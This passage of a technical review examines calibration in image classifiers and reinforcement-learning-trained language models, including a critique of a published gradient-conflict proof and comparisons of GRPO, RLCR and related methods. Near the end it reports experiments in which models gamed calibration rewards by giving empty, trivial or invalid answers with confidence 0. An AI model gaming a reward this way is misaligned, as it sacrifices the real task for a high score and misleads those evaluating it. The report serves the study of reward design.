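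Recent models in other fields are not always underconfident. A 2026 paper on time-series forecasting, also called *Beyond Accuracy*, found no systematic over- or underconfidence in five large pretrained models.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Accuracy falls when images become harder to recognise, and confidence usually falls by less. An overconfident network therefore becomes more overconfident, while an underconfident one may at first become better calibrated.

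Minderer and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy on ImageNet-C, which adds distortions such as blur and compression at five levels of severity. Both got worse as severity increased, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for other families. In most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on badly corrupted images. Larger networks lost less accuracy, so their confidence didn't need to fall as much to match it.

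They also tested three sets of uncorrupted images: ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set; ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions; and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Within each family, lower accuracy was associated with higher ECE across networks and test sets. In some families, ECE was close to a fixed power of the error rate. Part of this correlation comes from pooling easy and hard test sets, since a harder test set can worsen both accuracy and ECE for a single network. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about whether the more accurate of two networks is better calibrated on the same images.

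Minderer and colleagues point out that random noise in a network's outputs would raise both its error rate and its calibration error, which is a separate reason to expect some correlation. A network that is less disturbed by corruption could do better on both without any direct link between them.

Hekler and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their newer networks. On ImageNet-C, ECE and accuracy both fell as the corruption got worse. On ImageNet-V2, the ECEs of the newer networks fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while those of the older ones rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. ConvNeXt's ECE even fell slightly on ImageNet-A. The newer networks' ECEs fell because the networks started out underconfident and their accuracy dropped towards their confidence, not because their confidence predicted errors any better.

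This also explains why recalibration can do harm. Suppose a hypothetical two-label network is right on 86% of clean images with a confidence of 0.77. A temperature of about 0.67 raises its confidence to 0.86. On badly corrupted images, its accuracy is 58% and its raw confidence is 0.60, so it is already almost calibrated. Applying the temperature fitted on clean images raises its confidence there to 0.65, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 2 to 7 percentage points.

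EVA followed this pattern. At the fourth and fifth severity levels of ImageNet-C, every recalibration method raised its ECE. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at level four and 0.034 at level five. Recalibration also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is fairly mild. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT, which were initially overconfident, improved on both test sets because lowering their confidence was the right correction before and after the shift.

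Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt for applications that need reliable confidence, with temperature scaling to correct its underconfidence. Their results give this some support, since the newer networks still had lower ECEs than the older ones after recalibration, even under severe shift. But ConvNeXt was better calibrated without temperature scaling on the unusual images in ImageNet-A. The right temperature depends on how hard the images in use will be, which engineers often don't know when they fit it.

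### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the designs (ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT) on medical images. The datasets contained 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. Each task had two to seven classes.

ResNet and ConvNeXt, the two convolutional networks, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four datasets. On ImageNet, the architectures ranked differently, and accuracy and calibration appeared to conflict. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because they focus on local patterns and textures, but they did not test this.

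The ultrasound images also allow a much less precise comparison than the retinal scans. Even if all 780 ultrasound images had been available for testing, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 90% accuracy and constant confidence would have had a measured ECE of about 0.03 with the images split into 15 groups, so small differences in ECE on that dataset mean little.

Recalibration gave smaller improvements on the ultrasound images, X-rays and retinal scans than on ImageNet. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods, and the more flexible corrections lost the advantage they had on ImageNet. The flexible corrections have more values to estimate from the held-out images, and most of these datasets have far fewer held-out images than ImageNet.

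When Hekler and colleagues corrupted skin photographs in 15 ways, ECE rose as accuracy fell for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The same designs had shown the reverse on ImageNet-C. The researchers conclude that the earlier pattern came from training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than the architecture. The comparison shows that these designs don't always become better calibrated under shift. It can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the medical networks also started from pretrained weights and differed from the earlier ones in fine-tuning, classes and the kind of image.

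### Different ways of training, across 326 networks

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 public networks on ImageNet, more public networks than any of the other comparisons. Its calibration error is the geometric mean of ECE and a second measure computed class by class. With 1,000 classes, the second measure is very small, so the paper's scores are much lower than ordinary ECEs and can be compared only with each other.

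They report that more accurate networks had lower calibration error overall, but the relationship was weak, and they do not list accuracy among the qualities that correlate significantly with calibration error. More accurate convolutional networks tended to have higher calibration error, while more accurate transformers tended to have lower calibration error, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

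Networks with the same accuracy could differ greatly in calibration. Hiera-B and a version of DINOv2, both transformers pretrained without labels, had an accuracy of 85%, but Hiera-B's calibration error was 0.0130 and the DINOv2 model's was 0.0011.

Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups of networks that differed mainly in one aspect of training. Each row of the table gives the averages before and after the change.

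| Change in training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks: larger ImageNet training set | 82% → 84% | 0.0048 → 0.0026 |
| Transformers: larger ImageNet training set | 81% → 84% | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| Adversarial training | 82% → 74% | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| Pretraining without labels, then training only the last layer | 81% → 75% | 0.0047 → 0.0029 |
| Pretraining without labels, then training the whole network | 81% → 84% | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
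| Matching images to written labels | 81% → 74% | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

(Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. The networks in the last row learned from images paired with text and had no training on the ImageNet labels.)

Accuracy and calibration both improved in the first two rows and both got worse in the third and sixth. They moved in opposite directions in the fourth and fifth. The changes in calibration error are clearest in the first, second and sixth rows, where the p-values are below 0.05. The increase in the fifth row could easily be due to chance.

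The benefit of the larger training set seems to conflict with the BiT results, in which more pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. One possible reason is that Hesse and colleagues used raw confidences. If a larger training set mainly reduces overall overconfidence or underconfidence, temperature scaling would hide the benefit. Another possible reason is that the matched networks in Hesse and colleagues' comparison still differed in other parts of their training, while the BiT comparison used a single model family.

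Results on training time also conflicted. Longer pretraining slightly worsened the calibration of BiT. In the networks Hesse and colleagues tested, a modern set of training methods gave a calibration error of 0.0048 after 100 epochs, 0.0026 after 300 and 0.0030 after 600. When they limited their analysis to networks like those in earlier studies, they reproduced most of the earlier findings that their full set contradicted, so the choice of networks had produced many of the disagreements.

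### What unlike models can't show about cause

If newer networks are more accurate but less well calibrated than older ones, their higher accuracy may not be the cause of the worse calibration, because the networks also differ in design, size, data and training. Label smoothing, for example, can raise accuracy and, separately, lower confidence.

Adding more networks doesn't remove this problem. Many public networks share a design, a training set or a published list of settings, so 326 of them provide much less independent evidence than 326 separate experiments. Adjusting statistically for size or training data helps only if the sample includes suitable comparisons, such as large and small networks with otherwise similar training, and these may not exist for the newest designs.

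Selection can also bias these comparisons, because developers usually publish the networks that reached high accuracy and discard the others. Tao and colleagues suggest that this survivorship bias led to the belief that larger networks are worse calibrated, since researchers rarely looked at small networks that performed badly.

Even a perfect comparison would have to specify how the networks became more accurate, because engineers can raise accuracy only by changing the data, the design or the training, and each change can affect confidence differently. In the results of Hesse and colleagues, a larger training set and full fine-tuning after label-free pretraining both brought transformers or mixed groups of networks to 84% accuracy. Calibration error fell with the larger training set but, if anything, rose with the fine-tuning.

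## Whether the gradients for accuracy and calibration oppose each other

Ma and colleagues claim to prove that when a language model trained with RLVR is overconfident, the gradient for accuracy points against the gradient for calibration. They use this to explain experiments in which calibration rewards lowered accuracy. A proof about training might show that accuracy itself harms calibration, which comparing trained models can't do.

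The proof treats the model's accuracy as fixed at a step where it is changing. Restoring the term this omits reverses the result in the proof's setting, though a conflict can still arise in other settings.

### The policy gradient and the Fisher inner product

Take a single question. The model gives each possible response $y$, including its reasoning and answer, a probability $\pi_\theta(y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the accuracy on this question is $p = E[R]$. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise $p$:

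$$\nabla p = E[(R-p)\,g], \qquad g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

The vector $g(y)$, called the score function, points in the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. Training therefore makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. Ma and colleagues study group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which estimates $p$ from a group of responses to the same question. They use groups of eight.

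If the inner product of two gradients is positive, a small step that improves one objective also improves the other. But the ordinary inner product depends on how the weights encode the policy, and rescaling a single weight changes it. Ma and colleagues use the Fisher inner product instead:

$$\langle a, b\rangle = a^\top F^{-1} b, \qquad F = E[g g^\top].$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how much a small change in the weights alters the response probabilities. A step along $F^{-1}\nabla p$ follows the natural policy gradient, whose direction does not depend on how the weights encode the policy (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

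The proof also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. The Fisher inner product of the gradients of two averages, such as average correctness and average confidence, then equals the covariance of the underlying quantities across responses.

### Proposition 4.1 and certainty in correct answers

Proposition 4.1 is meant to explain where overconfidence comes from. According to the main text, any policy that maximises accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct response, unless the objective also rewards variety. The appendix proves a weaker claim, that every distribution over correct responses is optimal and that single-response policies are the extreme points of the set of optimal distributions. If a question has two correct solutions, a model that gives each half the time and a model that always gives the first both have an accuracy of 1.

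Training doesn't have to end at an extreme point either. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that for a fully flexible policy, a natural-gradient step multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends on its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. All correct responses have the same advantage, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Two correct responses that start at 0.2 and 0.1 will approach 2/3 and 1/3. Ordinary gradient steps on the logits favour the likelier response, so real training may still concentrate on one. That concentration comes from the update rule and not the objective, because splitting probability between the two correct responses gives the same expected reward as putting it all on one.

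Even a model that always gives the same correct response to a question is calibrated on that question, because its confidence and its success rate are both 1.

Overconfidence requires wrong answers, and Ma and colleagues explain these errors with a second argument. Response probabilities change continuously with the question, while correctness can change abruptly, so a model that is certain on a training question can remain certain on a similar question where the same response is wrong. This is plausible, and the effect resembles the overconfidence of image classifiers that fit their training images almost perfectly. But the argument doesn't show how often this happens or how similar the questions have to be.

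### The proof of Proposition 4.2

Let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence in response $y$, between 0 and 1, and let $c = E[\phi]$ be the average confidence on the question. The calibration objective is $J_{\text{cal}} = -\ell(c,p)$, where the loss $\ell$ compares average confidence with accuracy $p$. The simplest example is $(c-p)^2$.

The proposition makes two assumptions. The model is overconfident ($c > p$), and correct responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones ($\text{Cov}(R,\phi) > 0$). The proof then has four steps:

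1. The gradient of accuracy is $\nabla p = E[(R-p)g]$, and the gradient of average confidence is $\nabla c = E[(\phi-c)g]$.
2. By the chain rule, the gradient of the calibration objective is $-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\nabla c$.
3. The Fisher inner product of $\nabla p$ and $\nabla c$ is $\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$.
4. The inner product of the accuracy and calibration gradients is therefore $-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$. This is negative, because the loss rises with $c$ when the model is overconfident.

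The idea is that raising accuracy makes correct responses more common. Correct responses have higher confidence, so this also raises average confidence, which was already too high.

### The missing term

Step 2 of the proof is incomplete. The loss depends on both $c$ and $p$, and both change with the weights, but the proof differentiates only through $c$. This step cites an "Assumption 3" that is missing from the appendix and may have been that $p$ stays fixed.

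The correction below is the present text's own derivation and has not been through peer review. With both terms, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla J_{\text{cal}} = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\nabla c - \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p}\nabla p.$$

For the squared loss, the two derivatives are $2(c-p)$ and $-2(c-p)$. The inner product of $\nabla p$ with itself is $\text{Var}(R)$, so

$$\langle \nabla p, \nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle = 2(c-p)\bigl[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr].$$

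To find the sign, let $D$ be the average confidence on correct responses minus the average on wrong ones. Because $R$ is either 0 or 1, its variance is $p(1-p)$ and its covariance with $\phi$ is $p(1-p)D$. The bracket is therefore $p(1-p)(1-D)$. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so $D$ can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if every correct response has confidence 1 and every wrong one has confidence 0. In that case $c = p$ and the model isn't overconfident. So for an overconfident model that gets the question right some of the time, the inner product is positive and the two gradients don't oppose each other.

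Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, with confidence 0.8 on correct responses and 0.7 on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.73, which is 0.43 above its accuracy. The variance of $R$ is 0.21, and the covariance of $R$ and confidence is 0.021.

| | Calculation | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 4.2 | −2 × 0.43 × 0.021 | −0.018 |
| With the missing term | 2 × 0.43 × (0.21 − 0.021) | +0.163 |

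We can check whether the gap between confidence and accuracy grows or shrinks without using gradients. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.31 and the confidences on correct and wrong responses stay the same. Average confidence then rises from 0.730 to 0.731, so the gap shrinks from 0.430 to 0.421. In Proposition 4.2, the gap instead grows from 0.430 to 0.431 because the new confidence is compared with the old accuracy.

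Some training methods compare the model's confidence with a measured success rate that they treat as a constant. Proposition 4.2 gives the right sign for that update. In the example, though, average confidence can fall only if the model gives more wrong answers. Lowering it from 0.73 to 0.72 reduces accuracy from 0.3 to 0.2, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.43 to 0.52. Accuracy and calibration both get worse, so this example shows no tradeoff between them.

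The proposition also assumes that each response's confidence $\phi(y)$ stays fixed as the weights change. This fits verbalized confidence, where the number is part of the response, but not the product of the response's token probabilities, another measure that Ma and colleagues describe. With that product as the measure, the two assumptions can't both hold on one question. A correct response can't be more probable than all the correct responses combined, so the average confidence on correct responses is at most $p$. If wrong responses have lower confidence on average, the overall average is below $p$ and the model is underconfident.

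### When the gradients can still conflict

The corrected formula applies only to a single question with exact gradients and a fully flexible policy, and even in that case the gradients conflict if the model is underconfident. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, with confidence 0.6 on correct responses and 0.5 on wrong ones, so its average confidence is 0.58. Shifting probability from wrong responses to correct ones raises average confidence by only 0.1 percentage points for each point of accuracy gained. The gap between accuracy and confidence therefore widens, and the inner product of the two gradients is −0.063. Proposition 4.2 gives the wrong sign here too, because it omits a term, which makes the gradients of an underconfident model appear to agree.

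The choice of loss can also create a conflict. The main text of Ma and colleagues' paper calls $\ell$ a proper scoring rule, but the expected Brier score of a model that always reports $c$ is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, where the second term is base-rate variance. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, with confidence 0.4 on correct responses and 0.3 on wrong ones. Raising accuracy to 11% shrinks the gap between mean confidence and accuracy from 0.210 to 0.201. But with $c$ set to the mean confidence, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.134 to 0.138 because base-rate variance rises. The gradients for accuracy and the Brier score therefore conflict, although calibration improves.

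In a real network, the same weights affect every response to every question, so training can't change one probability alone. *Neural Network Compatible Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) notes that only the projection of the advantage onto the score functions enters the policy gradient. If no change in the weights can exploit a difference between responses, that difference doesn't affect the gradient. The Fisher inner product is then the covariance of the projected quantities, and its sign can differ from that of $\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$.

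For an overconfident model, a small step that raises accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy only if confidence rises by less than accuracy. A natural-gradient step on a fully flexible policy always meets this condition, because confidence rises $D$ times as much as accuracy, with $D < 1$. The condition can fail if shared weights make the network answer more decisively whenever it reasons better. For example, a step that raises accuracy by 1 point and confidence by 3 widens the gap by 2 points. GRPO follows ordinary gradients, which don't guarantee the condition even for a fully flexible policy. Training on one question can also raise confidence on another where accuracy hasn't changed, which is probably the most likely cause of overconfidence on unseen questions.

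Sampling noise can reverse the direction of individual updates. A model that is right 30% of the time with an average confidence of 40% is overconfident by 10 points. But in about 19% of groups of eight responses, at least four will be correct, and the model will look underconfident. Errors by the automatic checker add noise that averaging over more responses doesn't remove.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, has the model state its confidence after its answer. It applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. With a fully flexible policy, the confidence reward could then lower the stated number without changing the answers. But both rewards still update the same weights, and Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* that they can interfere this way. Ni, Bi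 and colleagues instead train a small separate network to predict correctness from the language model's internal activations, so confidence training can't affect the answers.

Accuracy and calibration objectives don't always compete when they share weights. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains one network on both and reports that accuracy and calibration improved together.

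Researchers could measure the angle between the gradients directly. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) does this for reasoning tokens and tool-use tokens in one model, and finds their gradients mostly close to perpendicular. The same measurement on answer and confidence tokens would show whether the proposed conflict occurs in practice. Ma and colleagues track the length of the policy gradient during training, which does not reveal its angle to the calibration gradient.

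### Other explanations

There seems to be no published reply to the proof of Proposition 4.2, but several papers analyse the same problem differently.

Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C²GSPG*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They measure confidence by the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities and add a cross-entropy penalty that pushes it towards 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The accuracy term has the sign of $r-m$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $m$ is the group's average reward. The calibration term has the sign of $r-c$, where $c$ is now the response's confidence. If rewards are 0 or 1, both terms are positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones.

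Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the two objectives always share a gradient direction doesn't follow from the signs alone. Two correct responses to the same question compete for probability. If the accuracy term mostly raises one response's probability and the calibration term mostly raises the other's, the total gradients can still point in different directions.

Partial credit can cause a conflict on a single response. For example, with a reward of 0.5, a group average of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.7, the accuracy term makes the response more likely while the calibration term makes it less likely.

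Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trace the problem to the design of the reward. In their setup, a correct answer given with confidence $c$ receives reward $f(c)$ and a wrong one receives $g(c)$. Their theorem gives conditions under which the model does best by reporting its true chance of success and never gains by deliberately lowering that chance. The reward must be proper, $f$ must not decrease as $c$ rises, $g$ must not increase, and $f(c)$ must be at least as large as $g(c)$ as $c$ approaches zero.

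The last condition limits how heavily a reward can weight calibration. Suppose we multiply the Brier penalty in the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* by $k$. At confidence $c$, a correct answer earns $1-k+2kc$ more than a wrong one, so the condition holds at every confidence only if $k \le 1$. With $k = 2$, a model that has a 30% chance of success and reports 0.3 earns −0.12 on average, less than the 0 it would earn by deliberately answering wrong with confidence 0. With the original penalty ($k = 1$), the same attempt earns 0.09 on average.

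Tan and colleagues also note that DCPO's confidence reward isn't proper, because it penalises the absolute difference from the target. The target is an equal mix of the group's accuracy and the response's own outcome. If the group's accuracy is 0.3, the target is 0.65 for a correct response and 0.15 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its response is correct is penalised 0.21 on average for reporting a confidence of 0.3, but only 0.15 for reporting 0.15. Ma and colleagues' theorem for DCPO assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they use.

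Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) study discrimination between correct and wrong responses to the same question in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. They prove that GRPO's gradient equals that of an objective that raises the average difference between the scores of correct and wrong responses, where a response's score is its mean log probability per token. Increasing this average doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC. For example, changing the score differences of three pairs from 1, 1 and 1 to 10, −1 and −1 raises the average but ranks the wrong response higher in two pairs. The theorem shows that GRPO can fail to improve discrimination, not that it must make discrimination worse.

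Overconfidence can also persist because the calibration gradient is too small. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* considers a model that states the same confidence in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of its responses. The total gradient on its choice of number is at most $2\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference in expected reward between the available numbers. If the model outputs 0.95 in 98% of its responses, the gradient is at most $0.04\Delta$. The model rarely outputs a lower number, so it gets little feedback that a lower number would earn more reward, even if the gradients for accuracy and calibration agree.

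*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that accuracy and calibration conflict when a student model learns from a teacher with more information. For example, a teacher that has seen a worked solution can be nearly certain of an answer that the student would often get wrong on its own. If the student copies the teacher's certainty along with its reasoning, it will be overconfident when working without the solution. The paper therefore keeps the teacher's guidance for the answers but trains the student's confidence on the student's own success rate.

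## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives a language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a careful solution, and a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states it with 10% or 99% confidence. Concern about the effect on calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* cites for the view that standard reinforcement learning often makes calibration worse.

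Most of the experiments use GRPO, which compares a group of responses to the same question. If response $i$ gets the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

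### Training for correctness alone

Claim 2 predicts that calibration worsens as this training raises accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested it by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems with GRPO. They took confidence from token probabilities and, separately, by asking the model for a number. These are their averages over five maths benchmarks:

| | Token probability, before → after | Stated number, before → after |
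|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE improved and AUROC got worse in both columns. Positive calibration error, which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, got worse for token probabilities and better for stated numbers. So whether this one training run supports or contradicts claim 2 depends on the measure and the source of the confidence.

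The positive calibration errors in the first column can't be right as defined. Positive calibration error is the ECE sum without the underconfident groups, so it can't exceed ECE, but after training it is listed as 0.362 and ECE as 0.248. Perhaps the code divides by the number of answers in the overconfident groups instead of by all answers, which would make the listed figure the average gap among those groups.

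That wouldn't explain another mismatch in the results for the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Ma and colleagues report that mean confidence rose above 0.98 during training, and their table lists an accuracy of 42.5%. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, about 0.55, but the table lists an ECE of 0.370. The 0.98 and the ECE may be based on different kinds of confidence. Ma and colleagues measure confidence as the product of token probabilities, so a 1,000-token response would need an average token probability of about 0.99998 to reach 0.98. They also present the rise from 0.312 to 0.362 as an AIME result, although in their table these are averages over five benchmarks. The evidence that training increased overconfidence in this model is therefore weak.

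The drop in AUROC doesn't have this problem, but it was specific to maths. When Ma and colleagues trained the same model on programming problems, AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.13 on all three test sets.

Other groups also used stated confidence to compare a model before and after training for correctness alone. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, which introduces the CalibSFT method, reports one such comparison. The last column below is accuracy plus ECE, which equals mean confidence if the model is overconfident in every confidence bin.

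| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 93% → 100% |
| Same model, six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 93% → 100% |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, maths | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 | 95% → 99% |
| CalibSFT study, maths | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 94% → 96% |
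| Same model, general questions | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 92% → 95% |
| Fan and colleagues, maths | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 91% → 91% |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 87% → 76% |

(HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.)

ECE fell in every row where accuracy rose substantially and rose in the other two. Confidence went up by a few points in most rows. On the kind of task used in training, accuracy went up by more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. On other tasks, accuracy barely changed and the gap widened. Claim 2, read as a statement about ECE, therefore fails on the trained task and holds on some untrained ones, though the rise in ECE there can't be attributed to a gain in accuracy.

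The falling ECEs are weak evidence that the models became better at judging their own answers. After training on HotpotQA, the model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* behaved almost exactly like a policy that always reports a confidence of 1.0, whose ECE equals its failure rate. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, only because it got about 90% of them right.

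AUROC is more informative here, and it rose in some cases and fell in others. Part of the reason may be how researchers obtain the model's confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* prompted the untrained model to include a confidence in its response, but appended a sentence to the trained model's finished response asking for one. Fan and colleagues found that much of the information was lost when the model wrote a single number. When they instead averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, AUROC for their GRPO model on maths rose from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining. The untrained model scored 0.765 by the same method, so training for correctness clearly improved discrimination in this experiment.

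Learning to reason may also improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes better stated confidence to "slow thinking", in which a model tries alternatives, checks its answer and backtracks. Such a model has often written "maybe" or found an error before it states its confidence. But reasoning models differ from ordinary chat models in much of their training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA, and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other datasets.

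### Predicting random outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of outcomes they could not know for certain, such as whether a particular experiment will succeed. The reward was the negative of the log loss, so a model earned the most reward on average by reporting the true probability.

Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". A tiny model had to learn one probability for each category, choosing from 0.01 to 0.99. With GRPO, it learned to report 0.99 for every category whose true chance was above one half and 0.01 for every category below. Two other algorithms, and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, learned the true probabilities:

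| Training algorithm | Artificial data: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

(RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group. PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward.)

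The right half of the table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a language model that Bereket and Leskovec trained on real data to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect some property of a cell.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes overconfidence because it gives small gains the same weight as large losses. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and half of the responses in a group predict 0.80 while the other half predict 0.95. A prediction of 0.95 earns 0.17 more than 0.80 when the event happens and 1.39 less when it doesn't, so 0.80 earns 0.14 more on average. After the division, the higher-scoring prediction has an advantage of +1 and the other has −1, whether or not the event happens. Since 0.95 scores higher 80% of the time, its average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and training makes it more likely. As the group moves towards higher predictions, training favours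 0.99 over 0.95 in the same way.

Accuracy was almost the same under all four algorithms, because Bereket and Leskovec counted a prediction as correct if it was on the right side of 0.5. The overconfidence did not improve accuracy and was caused by one division in the GRPO algorithm, so the GRPO result is not evidence that reinforcement learning forces a choice between accuracy and calibration.

### Adding a calibration reward

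Claim 3 is that adding a calibration objective to training lowers success. The most widely tested objective comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* and is used in reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model works through the question, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $c$. Its reward is $y - (c-y)^2$, the outcome $y$ minus the Brier penalty.

The researchers trained three models with this reward and compared them with the same models trained for correctness alone:

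| Model and test | Accuracy, correctness only → RLCR | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 |

Accuracy was slightly lower with RLCR in all four comparisons, by an average of 0.6 points. Each difference is weak evidence on its own, since the HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions and a score of 62% would typically vary by about 1.5 points by chance. But all four differences are in the same direction, which suggests that RLCR reduces accuracy slightly. The calibration gains are much too large to be explained by chance.

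Accuracy on other datasets also varied. After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR version of Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than the correctness-only version on six other datasets (56.2% against 53.9%). After training on maths, it was less accurate on five other datasets (50.9% against 52.5%). The RLCR version had much lower ECE both times.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* includes the third arm needed for a fair test of claim 3, a second model trained to judge the first model's answers. On maths, this arm had the same ECE as RLCR (0.10) and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On the datasets outside training, RLCR had better calibration and discrimination. The second model was as large as the first, so this arm roughly doubles the size of the system.

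In further experiments in the same paper, accuracy fell to zero when the reward consisted only of the calibration penalty, applied to the whole response. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which earn a perfect calibration score. Applying the penalty only to the uncertainty analysis and the stated confidence kept accuracy at 62.0% on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.08.

The researchers also replaced the Brier penalty with log loss, which in theory can make a deliberately wrong answer earn more reward than an honest attempt. They built a guessing game where the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. With the Brier penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time. With log loss, it learned to give an invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. On HotpotQA, where the model is more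 likely to be right, the log-loss version still reached 59.5% accuracy, about three points below ordinary training.

An accuracy loss can also have little to do with calibration. When the researchers added a short round of supervised training on worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR on maths, accuracy on other datasets dropped to 43.8%. They read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, a behaviour learned from maths training. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

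### Why later tests of RLCR disagree

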